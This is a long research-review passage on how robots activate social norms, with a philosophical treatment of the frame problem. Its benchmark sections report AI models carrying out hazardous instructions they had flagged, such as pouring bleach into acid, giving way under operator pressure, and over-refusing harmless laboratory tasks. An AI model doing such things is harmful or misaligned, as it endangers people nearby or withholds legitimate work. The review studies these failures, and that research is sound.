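NormAct provides the most direct evidence for missed activations in simulated robots, since its planners often broke norms that they followed after a hint. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a test of hazards, shows how easily one could overcount missed activations. It gave six vision-language models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one task, a model has to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Bans on such actions count as norms, although they are much more serious than a rule about whispering.

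The models answered questions in chat about what a robot should do, and also controlled a simulated robot arm. They chose or carried out the hazardous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of arm episodes. All of the increase came from the three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which rose from 2% to 80%.

When models controlled a robot step by step and did something unsafe, they had flagged the hazard beforehand in 55% of cases, so most of these failures were probably not missed activations. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its report. The relevant norm was evidently active, but the model followed the instruction instead.

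In another 32% of the unsafe episodes, the models didn't mention the hazard, and in the remaining 13% or so they mentioned it without treating it as a hazard. These episodes are the best candidates for missed activations. The figures are rough because some models output little of their reasoning, and a model that doesn't mention bleach may not have detected the label.

Results from a physical robot are consistent with this, though the instructions were openly harmful. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), two models that had refused 76% and 100% of such requests in text refused none in 201 trials with a real two-armed robot. The paper notes that a robot may also fail to refuse because it can't recognise the objects or predict what will happen, so these trials can't be counted as missed activations without further tests.

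### Evidence of spurious activations

Over-refusal, in which a system turns down a harmless request, is the closest failure to the bread knife example that researchers have measured. Alt gave the models harmless versions of the same tasks, replacing the knife with a wooden spoon and the bacterial culture with a sterile liquid. When controlling the arm or its text-based equivalent, GPT-6 Astra left 28% of these tasks undone and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, compared with 9–12% for the other four models.

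Some of these tasks went unfinished for reasons other than spurious activation. Across the models, 37% followed a failed movement or other robot command, which is an execution problem. The GPT models also often stopped to ask whether they could pour a harmless liquid down the sink, and a laboratory manager might well want them to ask. But they had more trouble in the laboratory than in the household, which suggests that laboratory cues activated unnecessary caution.

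Claude Fable 5.2 made a different kind of mistake, giving way after it had refused. It carried out the hazardous instruction immediately in only 2 of 220 episodes of step-by-step control and left at most 12% of the harmless tasks undone, so it distinguished hazardous instructions from harmless ones quite well. But it gave way in 54 more episodes after the operator insisted. Those can't be missed activations, because the model had already declined. Preventing them requires a rule about who may override a refusal, and a lower activation threshold wouldn't help.

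A low rate of harmful actions is hard to interpret without a matching set of harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) includes such a set for this reason and notes that indiscriminate refusal also causes clinical harm.

Tests of AI assistants isolate spurious activation better, although they use personal preferences instead of norms. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) asked ten language models to write formal messages for users who liked things such as jokes, emojis or bold type. Only some of these preferences suited the message. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable preferences but also 86% of the unsuitable ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.1. GPT-5.2 did better, with 87% and 41%, or a d′ of about 1.4.

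All ten models could recall every preference, so missing knowledge didn't cause the misapplications. An instruction to use only appropriate preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplications to 13% and left its appropriate uses at 85%. The model could evidently tell which preferences suited a formal letter, but without the instruction it mostly applied stored preferences regardless of context.

Newer models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, pairs of situations where a user's preference should guide the answer in only one. The models used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of the pairs that counted. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn when given four replies to pick from, but when it wrote its own answer, it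 told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

No published robot test seems to measure spurious activation of ordinary social norms. Over-refusal covers only prohibitions, so even less is known about robots that act unnecessarily because they activate a prescription that doesn't apply.

### Evidence of stale activations

The best evidence on stale activation comes from instructions that users withdraw during a conversation. Zhu gave language models programming tasks with extra requirements, each to add a particular empty function, and then withdrew one. A small model with 8 billion parameters still followed the withdrawn requirement in 1.1% of cases when there were two requirements, 23.8% when there were five and 40.3% when there were eight. Two stronger models never did so in about 600 cases each.

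The error appeared as soon as the user withdrew the requirement, and it did not measurably grow or fade over later turns. In the café calculation, by contrast, a recently used norm loses activation over time. A robot whose prompt still contains an old instruction might keep following it for the rest of the shift.

Zhu also compared several remedies with the small model:

| What the model received | Withdrawn requirement still followed |
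|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| An irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| A note that the requirement no longer applied | 8.7% |
| A note with a positive replacement | 4.7% |
| A new list of only the current requirements | 0% |

The new list worked best, but with it the checking program could not read 6.0% of the answers, compared with 0.2% for the conversation alone. These results suggest that when a robot leaves the reading room, rebuilding its list of active norms works better than adding a line saying that whispering is no longer necessary.

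In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models can go wrong after a user proposes a change and then rejects it. If a volunteer said "Shall we have the robot whisper in here? No, leave it," a robot with this weakness might start whispering. That would be a spurious activation, because the whispering rule never came into force.

*When Instructions Change* (2026) traces such failures to losing track of which instructions are still in force, and argues that a priority score can't represent that someone has revoked an instruction. The same objection applies to robots that give each norm a single relevance score. *StateWise* (2026) addresses the problem by training models to track constraints as they change.

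In these tests, the user says that the instruction has ended. A robot at the café door has to notice for itself that the norm of quiet has stopped applying. The nearest robot study, Wang and Srivastava's *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), concerns the locations of objects rather than norms. It simulated homes in which a resident fell ill for ten days and then recovered. On the first day of the illness, the share of displaced objects that the robot located on its first guess dropped to about a third, and it fell about as sharply when normal life resumed.

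Some of the simulated robots kept written notes, which recorded that a glass had moved to the bedroom but never the reason, that somebody was ill. The robots therefore couldn't tell from the notes when the new location would stop being right. A robot that learns "whisper in the hall" during an exam, without recording the exam, would have the same problem the next day.

Nobody seems to have measured how long a social norm stays active in a robot after its context ends. Reports from robots in daily use don't provide this measurement if they put all norm violations into one class, as *The impact of intelligent robot service failures on customer responses* does. A simple way to measure it would be to move a robot between two rooms with different norms and record when its behaviour changed.

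### Similar slips in people

Norman examined about 1,000 human slips, including many that the psychologist James Reason had collected. Some resemble the errors of a robot that misreads its context. One person picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in", which would have been fine for a knock at the door. Norman calls this a mode error, in which a person misclassifies the situation and does what would suit a different one.

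Other slips resemble spurious activation. Someone who meant to fetch the car stopped in the back porch and put on gardening boots, following a familiar routine instead. Reason observed that people are most likely to slip into frequent and recent routines, much as the robot habitually offers coffee. A missed activation resembles standing at an open refrigerator with no idea why you came.

Later memory experiments study stale activation, which has no clear place in Norman's categories. Participants learn to respond to a particular cue, are told that the task is over, and then see the cue again. Some still respond, as *Habitual prospective memory in preschool children* recounts, and do so more often when the cue is conspicuous. The cause is disputed. According to *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors*, the cue may retrieve the old intention automatically,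 or people may still be watching for the cue.

Robot researchers could use a control from these experiments. *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions* describes also showing participants unusual items that were never cues, so that researchers can separate the effect of a leftover intention from surprise. For a robot that has just left the reading room, the old cue could be a bookshelf in the café and the control a large plant.

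The comparison is limited because Norman's collection can't show how common each slip is. People record the slips they notice, and most slips probably have several causes. In Norman's account, a person has to detect a mismatch between what they intended and what they did to notice a slip. A robot that mistakes a service for a lecture still acts as planned, so it has to watch how people react to find the error, because checking its actions against its plan would reveal nothing wrong.

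### How people judge the errors

*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) reviews some of the still sparse research on how people react to robots that break norms. People tend to forgive a robot's mistakes more readily if it appears to have emotions, especially if it has a physical body. Among people, breaking a norm that nobody considers critical can even strengthen the feeling of belonging to a group. A robot might get the same benefit from humming in a café, though probably not at a funeral.

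*When Robots Say No* (2025) notes that outright refusal can also undermine trust and cooperation, while blind obedience can be unsafe, and that studies of people's reactions are mostly small and hard to reproduce. None of this research seems to compare missed, spurious and stale activations. People may well judge them differently, since a mourner knows at once what the robot did wrong, while a café customer who doesn't know where the robot has been can't tell why it is whispering.

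Admitting the mistake may help, because people who acknowledge their errors are more likely to be forgiven. In the café, the robot could say that it has just come from the reading room. At the service, it would have to show the apology on its screen or wait until the tea, because speaking would break the silence again.

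## Norm relevance and the frame problem

When a robot activates the wrong norms, its designers can often find and repair a fault, such as a badly worded end condition. Some philosophers suspect a deeper obstacle, because an agent has to find the small part of its knowledge that matters at the moment, and they doubt that any program could do this across the range of situations people deal with. They call this the frame problem, after a much narrower puzzle in logic.

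### What an action leaves unchanged

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the narrow puzzle goes back to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wrote about describing the effects of actions in formal logic in 1969. Suppose the designers of the community centre's robot write two rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{Colour}(x, c)\ \text{holds after}\ \text{Paint}(x, c)\\
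&\text{Position}(x, p)\ \text{holds after}\ \text{Move}(x, p)
\end{aligned}$$

A robot paints a chair blue and then moves it to the garden. It can prove from its rules that the chair is in the garden, but not that the chair is still blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. The designers could add a frame axiom, which is a statement that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. But they would need one for almost every pairing of an action with a property, so 50 actions and 200 properties would require nearly 10,000 axioms.

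A better solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The robot then has to drop its conclusion about the chair's colour if the chair lands in a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because adding a statement to a classical theory never cancels a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. This took years, partly because early versions gave odd results even for very simple stories, but several solutions now work well enough for logic-based AI. The planner that would not take pictures in the washroom relied on a similar default.

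The default is useful for norms because a robot that has recognised a memorial service doesn't have to prove that the service is still going on after every tray it carries. But services end without any action by the robot, so a robot that relied on the default alone would keep a service's norms active after the service had ended.

The default also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the situation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point by inventing the "fridgeon". Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes every particle. Robot designers face a less contrived version of this problem. "A service is under way" is a much better description of a hall to carry forward by default than "somebody is speaking", because it stays true for an hour instead of changing at every pause.

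### Three robots and a bomb

The wider problem is what an agent should think about at all. *Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) illustrates it with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored this fact but never worked out what it implied. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still adding to its list of things to ignore when its bomb goes off.

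A robot at the community centre could make R1's mistake with a norm. Staff might ask it to bring a trolley from the hall to the café during a memorial service, while the book of condolence is lying on the trolley. The robot could wheel the book out of the room even if it had stored both the book's location and a norm against taking away things that mourners are using.

Dennett argues that better predictions wouldn't be enough to solve the frame problem. Even if R1D1 had an exact probability for every effect of its actions, including 0.5 that the door opens inwards and 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon, it would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others. Similarly, the earlier calculations about the hall gave the probability that a norm applies only after somebody had chosen which contexts and cues to include.

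Fodor thought the search for relevant facts has no natural boundary, because anything could turn out to matter when an agent works out what an action will change, as when a scientist tests a theory. He compared the agent's problem to Hamlet's, which was knowing when to stop thinking. Fast lookup doesn't solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to think of those two words first. Similarly, a robot could retrieve all its norms about peanuts at once, but only if it had already realised that peanuts were relevant.

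Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original frame problem. Dennett keeps the name for the wider problem because solving the narrow one may only move the difficulty elsewhere. He seems to be right about norms. The default assumption lets a robot keep applying the norm of silence until the service ends, but the robot still has to notice the signs that the service has ended.

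### The argument applied to norms

Applied to norms, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any fact can bear on whether a norm applies.
2. A robot can't check all facts against all norms.
3. A rule for ignoring some of the facts needs its own judgement of relevance.
4. Therefore, no finite procedure guarantees that the robot will activate the right set of norms.

Remote facts certainly can bear on norms. The time of sunset affects whether a robot should press coffee on a visitor who is fasting for Ramadan, and the colour of a cup matters at the centre because the blue ones belong to the bowls club. But it's easy to read too much into this. For every fact *f*, somebody could think of a situation *s* in which it matters. It doesn't follow that there is a situation in which every fact matters:

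$$\forall f\, \exists s\; \text{Relevant}(f, s) \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad \exists s\, \forall f\; \text{Relevant}(f, s)$$

At any particular lunch, nearly everything the robot knows is irrelevant. The premise shows only that the designers can't safely delete the sunset times.

Unlike the facts that matter when handling a bomb, most of a social norm's conditions must be things that ordinary members of the community can recognise. People could hardly follow a norm, or demand that others follow it, if it depended on facts they couldn't find out. This greatly narrows the search for a norm's usual conditions, but it helps less with exceptions. For example, nobody writes down in advance that a helper may shout during a eulogy if a toddler is about to pull over a candlestick, though everyone in the hall would immediately agree.

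Whether a robot can check everything depends on what the checking involves. With 10,000 facts and 300 norms, there are three million pairs, and a computer that made a million checks per second would finish in three seconds. But facts often matter in combination, as with the waiter who may drink soda only when he isn't working. To try every set of three facts against every norm, the computer would need

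$$\binom{10{,}000}{3} \times 300 \approx 5 \times 10^{13}$$

checks, which would take it more than a year and a half. A robot that stores its norms as conditional rules avoids this by looking up only the conditions in each rule. If each of the 300 norms has four conditions, that makes 1,200 lookups. Checking is therefore cheap as long as the rules are complete.

Deciding whether a norm applies becomes slow again when its exceptions aren't written down or the robot doesn't yet have the facts. Like R1D1, the robot could keep deriving new facts from stored ones without ever finishing. Other facts take time to collect, such as whether a visitor is fasting. A planner can skip most comparisons by looking up only the prohibitions on a proposed plan, but no similar method lets a robot check for an exception that nobody has thought of.

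A robot can ignore a fact without first judging it irrelevant. For example, a robot without a thermometer ignores the temperature of the soup. The premise about ignoring facts is therefore false if it means that the robot has to judge each fact first, as R2D1 mistakenly did. People may ignore most prohibitions just as easily. In an example from Malle and colleagues, some beaches permit nudity and others don't, so visitors to certain beaches need an explicit ban. Murder is banned on every beach, but visitors don't have to think of that ban when they arrive, since they aren't considering murder.

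Still, a designer, evolution or training has to determine what an agent ignores. Defenders of AI have replied to Fodor that any reasoner with limited time, including a person, has to stop deliberating at some point. Fodor answered that this doesn't settle when to stop. Any fixed boundary designers set will probably exclude something important on some occasion. The robot without a thermometer, for example, will eventually hand a child scalding soup.

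With these qualifications, the argument shows that no fixed procedure can guarantee that a robot will select the right norms in an open-ended setting. But this conclusion is weak, because it doesn't limit how well a procedure can perform. The robot might make a mistake on one occasion in ten or one in ten million, and the argument gives no reason to expect either rate.

A chess computer can play very well with no guarantee of finding the perfect move. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, cite Claude Shannon's estimate that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. No computer could search them all, but IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People have no guarantee either, and Dennett observes that intelligent people often overlook obvious flaws in their plans. He suggests that they avoid worse trouble by remembering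 stories about other people's mistakes and checking their progress often.

### Stored contexts and Dreyfus's regress

Storing norms in clusters by context is an obvious way to limit the search. Marvin Minsky proposed a similar solution for knowledge in general. Programmers would describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and list the facts that normally matter in each. He called these descriptions frames, which is another use of the word.

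In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Hubert Dreyfus (2007) objects that a program first has to know which situation it is in. To recognise a birthday party, it must pick out the relevant facts about the room, and on Minsky's approach it would need a frame for that too. It would then need another frame to choose that one, and so on endlessly. Dreyfus concluded that the whole approach was mistaken and that storing more facts wouldn't fix it.

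The regress begins only if the program has to reason about which features to use. Pepper, the robot that learned five kinds of room, didn't have to, because training had already determined which features of an image its neural network used. Pepper therefore needed no further context to select them. People also get the gist of a scene so quickly that they have little time for a long chain of inferences.

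A version of the objection still applies, though. Suppose a drama group is rehearsing a funeral scene in the hall, with candles, dark clothes, and people sitting in silence while a man reads at the front. A recogniser like Pepper's, if it had learned to tell events apart, would probably classify this as a memorial service. The man's script has pencil marks on it, and a woman in the front row keeps asking him to start again, but these details seem important only to somebody who has already thought of a play. The robot would keep quiet about lunch, though the actors would be glad to hear about it. This error is harmless, but mistaking a real service for a rehearsal would do harm.

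Dennett's objection to stored frames and scripts is more practical. He says they "pre-solve" the problems that designers expect an agent to meet. The agent does well while events stay close to the script. When events depart from it, the agent can't recover gracefully and behaves like an insect stuck in a routine. It then has to wait for its designers to add a provision for that case. People also rely on stereotypes, but they have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

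Robots can now learn from correction, so designers no longer have to fix every error themselves. If an actor tells a robot that what it is seeing is only a rehearsal, the robot can store rehearsals as a new context. But that won't prepare it for the next kind of event nobody expected.

### Direct responses to features

Feature-first activation seems to avoid the regress because the robot never has to name the context. Rodney Brooks took a similar approach when he built robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of a stored description of the world. They had no description that could go out of date, and Brooks thought this was why one of his simulated robots could handle the frame problem.

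Dreyfus considers this an important advance but thinks it sidesteps the problem, because the robots respond to fixed features and not to what those features mean in context. He makes a similar objection to Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game in which the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block comes close, a rule determines the response, so the programmers had decided what could be relevant before the game began.

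Features that activate norms can change their meaning in the same way. Suppose a robot directly links candles to a norm of silence, which works well at memorial services. Then the power fails in the café, the staff put candles on the tables, and the customers need somebody to tell them loudly where the exit is. The link activates the wrong norm. The designers could add an exception for power cuts, but then the robot would have to recognise a power cut. Feature-first activation worked at the blood donation session because queues, uniforms and people lying down had their usual meanings there.

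Dreyfus prefers an account from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in which experience changes how a situation looks to the learner. People who know a city well, for example, can see which way to go. If a response turns out badly, the learner begins to distinguish situations that used to look alike. On this view, an experienced volunteer would see the power cut as a different kind of occasion from the start, and would never have to set aside the usual meaning of candles. This is a plausible description of skill, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Dreyfus doesn't explain how people work out what is relevant in unfamiliar situations.

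Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars have suggested a different mechanism. In their model, many specialised processes run in parallel, each assessing relevance separately, and a shared workspace combines their contributions. Designers could apply this model to a robot by giving every norm its own detector, so that no central process had to search the whole store. This would greatly reduce the work of searching. But a detector for the norm of silence would still respond only to conditions set by its designers or learned in training, and the candles in the café could still trigger it.

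### Smaller worlds and shared decisions

Designers can also restrict where the robot works. In the 1960s and early 1970s, AI programmers limited their programs to "micro-worlds", artificial situations with a small, fixed number of features that could matter. They hoped to extend their methods to everyday life later, but Dreyfus reports that none of the attempts succeeded. This failure is less worrying for designers who want a useful robot for one community centre rather than a theory of the human mind, because their robot doesn't need to work outside that setting.

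But a building open to the public is not a micro-world. If the hall hosts 200 events a year and 98% are of types the staff have listed, about four will be of an unlisted type. Even at a listed type of event, a visitor may faint, be fasting or bring a toddler. A narrow deployment makes surprises rarer and keeps the list short enough for staff to check, but it doesn't settle how the robot should respond to a surprise. At the four unlisted events, the robot should at least be able to recognise that nothing on its list fits and call a member of staff.

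In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) build on the philosophical idea that a mind can extend into the things a person uses, such as a notebook. They argue that norms are also "extended" because they depend on external cues and on how agents apply them in particular situations. People and robots may therefore have to negotiate what counts as a normative context, and calling somebody may be part of that negotiation as well as a way to get a missing fact.

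Suppose a family holds a "celebration of life" in the hall, with songs and a buffet, and half the guests wear black. The robot may be unable to tell by watching whether announcements are welcome, because nobody has decided. If it asks, and the daughter of the deceased replies that short announcements are fine between songs, her answer settles the matter for everyone. The kind of occasion people are attending depends partly on what they agree it is, whereas the bomb in Dennett's example stays on the wagon whether or not the robot asks about it.

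The robot still has to realise that there is something to ask about, and to interpret the answer sensibly. Dennett retells a story of McCarthy's about the second difficulty. In a puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests that they all walk to a bridge upstream. When told that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, he replies that it doesn't exclude one either. After the puzzler rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse.

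The daughter left just as much unsaid when she gave permission. She didn't add that the robot should wait if her brother is crying at the piano when a song ends. A person would understand this without being told, and a robot that negotiates contexts with people needs the same kind of understanding.

### Models that learn what matters

Trained models handle the problem without an explicit rule for selecting facts. Everything in a language model's prompt can influence its output, and the weights learned in training determine how much each part matters. A current vision-language model shown the rehearsal might well mention the script and the woman in the front row, although nobody had listed them as cues.

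Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus overlooked this kind of possibility. He had reasoned that a chess program couldn't search every line of play. He didn't expect a mathematical shortcut, and he thought using rules of thumb to narrow the search would fail because experts can't put their knowledge into rules. But Deep Blue also had a store of 700,000 past grandmaster games. When it reached a position from one of them, it checked which move the player had chosen and how the game had ended. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, taking account of how often players had chosen them and how highly those players ranked. Sometimes it played a move from the stored games without calculating at all.

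Deep Blue could therefore use the experts' judgement without anyone turning it into general rules, and Martin and Williams see a similarity to generative AI. The comparison works quite well for norms. When people write about a funeral, they mention what mattered and leave out the colour of the walls, so a large body of text is also a record of what people find relevant. But while a chess position either matches a stored one or doesn't, no two funerals are exactly alike, so a model has to determine which similarities matter, and it can get this wrong.

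*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) is more sceptical. It draws on Martin Heidegger's view that things have meaning for people as part of a world they care about, and argues that language models simulate such connections in words without any grounding in a life of their own. This may be true, but it doesn't establish how often a robot will make mistakes such as interrupting a eulogy. A robot that cares about nothing could still make fewer of them than a distracted volunteer.

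Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, applies Dreyfus's argument to theories that treat the mind as a system for predicting its own input, and suggests that some of the issues are even more acute for them. If so, the frame problem isn't confined to programs that store facts as sentences. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, consider systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge, and conclude that these have come closer to refuting Dreyfus but have not fully done so. One of their examples of common sense is the unwritten rule against checking your phone in a job interview. Current language models can easily state this rule, so a better test would be whether a robot that brings a message into a room during an interview holds it until later without being told to.

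*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) discusses putting the frame problem to language models as a written prompt. Whoever writes such a prompt has already done much of the work of selecting the relevant facts. A paragraph about a battery, a wagon and a bomb leaves out almost everything else in the room, whereas a robot's camera would show all of it. The results from NormAct suggest that this selection matters, since planners followed far more norms after someone had described the relevant facts.

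Dennett remarks that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs, unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time. A planner fails in much the same way when it can explain the norm of queueing but drives past the queue. Such failures come in degrees and researchers can count them, so the useful question for learned models is how reliably they pick out what matters, especially in rare combinations of circumstances, where they have few examples to learn from. Researchers can't answer that question with the philosophical argument, but they can use it to decide where to look for mistakes.

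### Norms with open-ended exceptions

The frame problem may also bear on what moral norms are like. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) use it to argue that general principles without exceptions probably can't capture all of morality, and that people don't need such principles to master it.

The claim about people is easier to accept. Children learn when they may break a promise long before they can state a principle that covers every case, and many adults never can. Language models also provide some support, since they apply many norms correctly without a list of exceptionless rules, though they make mistakes.

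The claim about morality itself is harder to establish. The rules of chess have no exceptions and determine the best result each player can force from any position, but nobody can work out that result for most positions. Perhaps morality also has exact principles that are too complicated for people to state or use. Horgan and Timmons say only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for the claim.

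Social norms probably have fewer hidden principles than morality might, because they depend on what a community actually follows and demands. "Keep your voice down in the reading room" has exceptions for emergencies, visitors who are hard of hearing, and the children's story hour on Saturdays. Adding "other things being equal" would make the norm exceptionless, but Dennett points out that people use that phrase to avoid specifying which other things they mean, so storing it would not help a robot recognise a story hour.

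Designers should therefore treat a stored norm as a default and make exceptions easy to add. Library staff don't have to foresee the story hour when they enter the norm of quiet, as long as the robot can accept the exception when a librarian explains it on the first Saturday.
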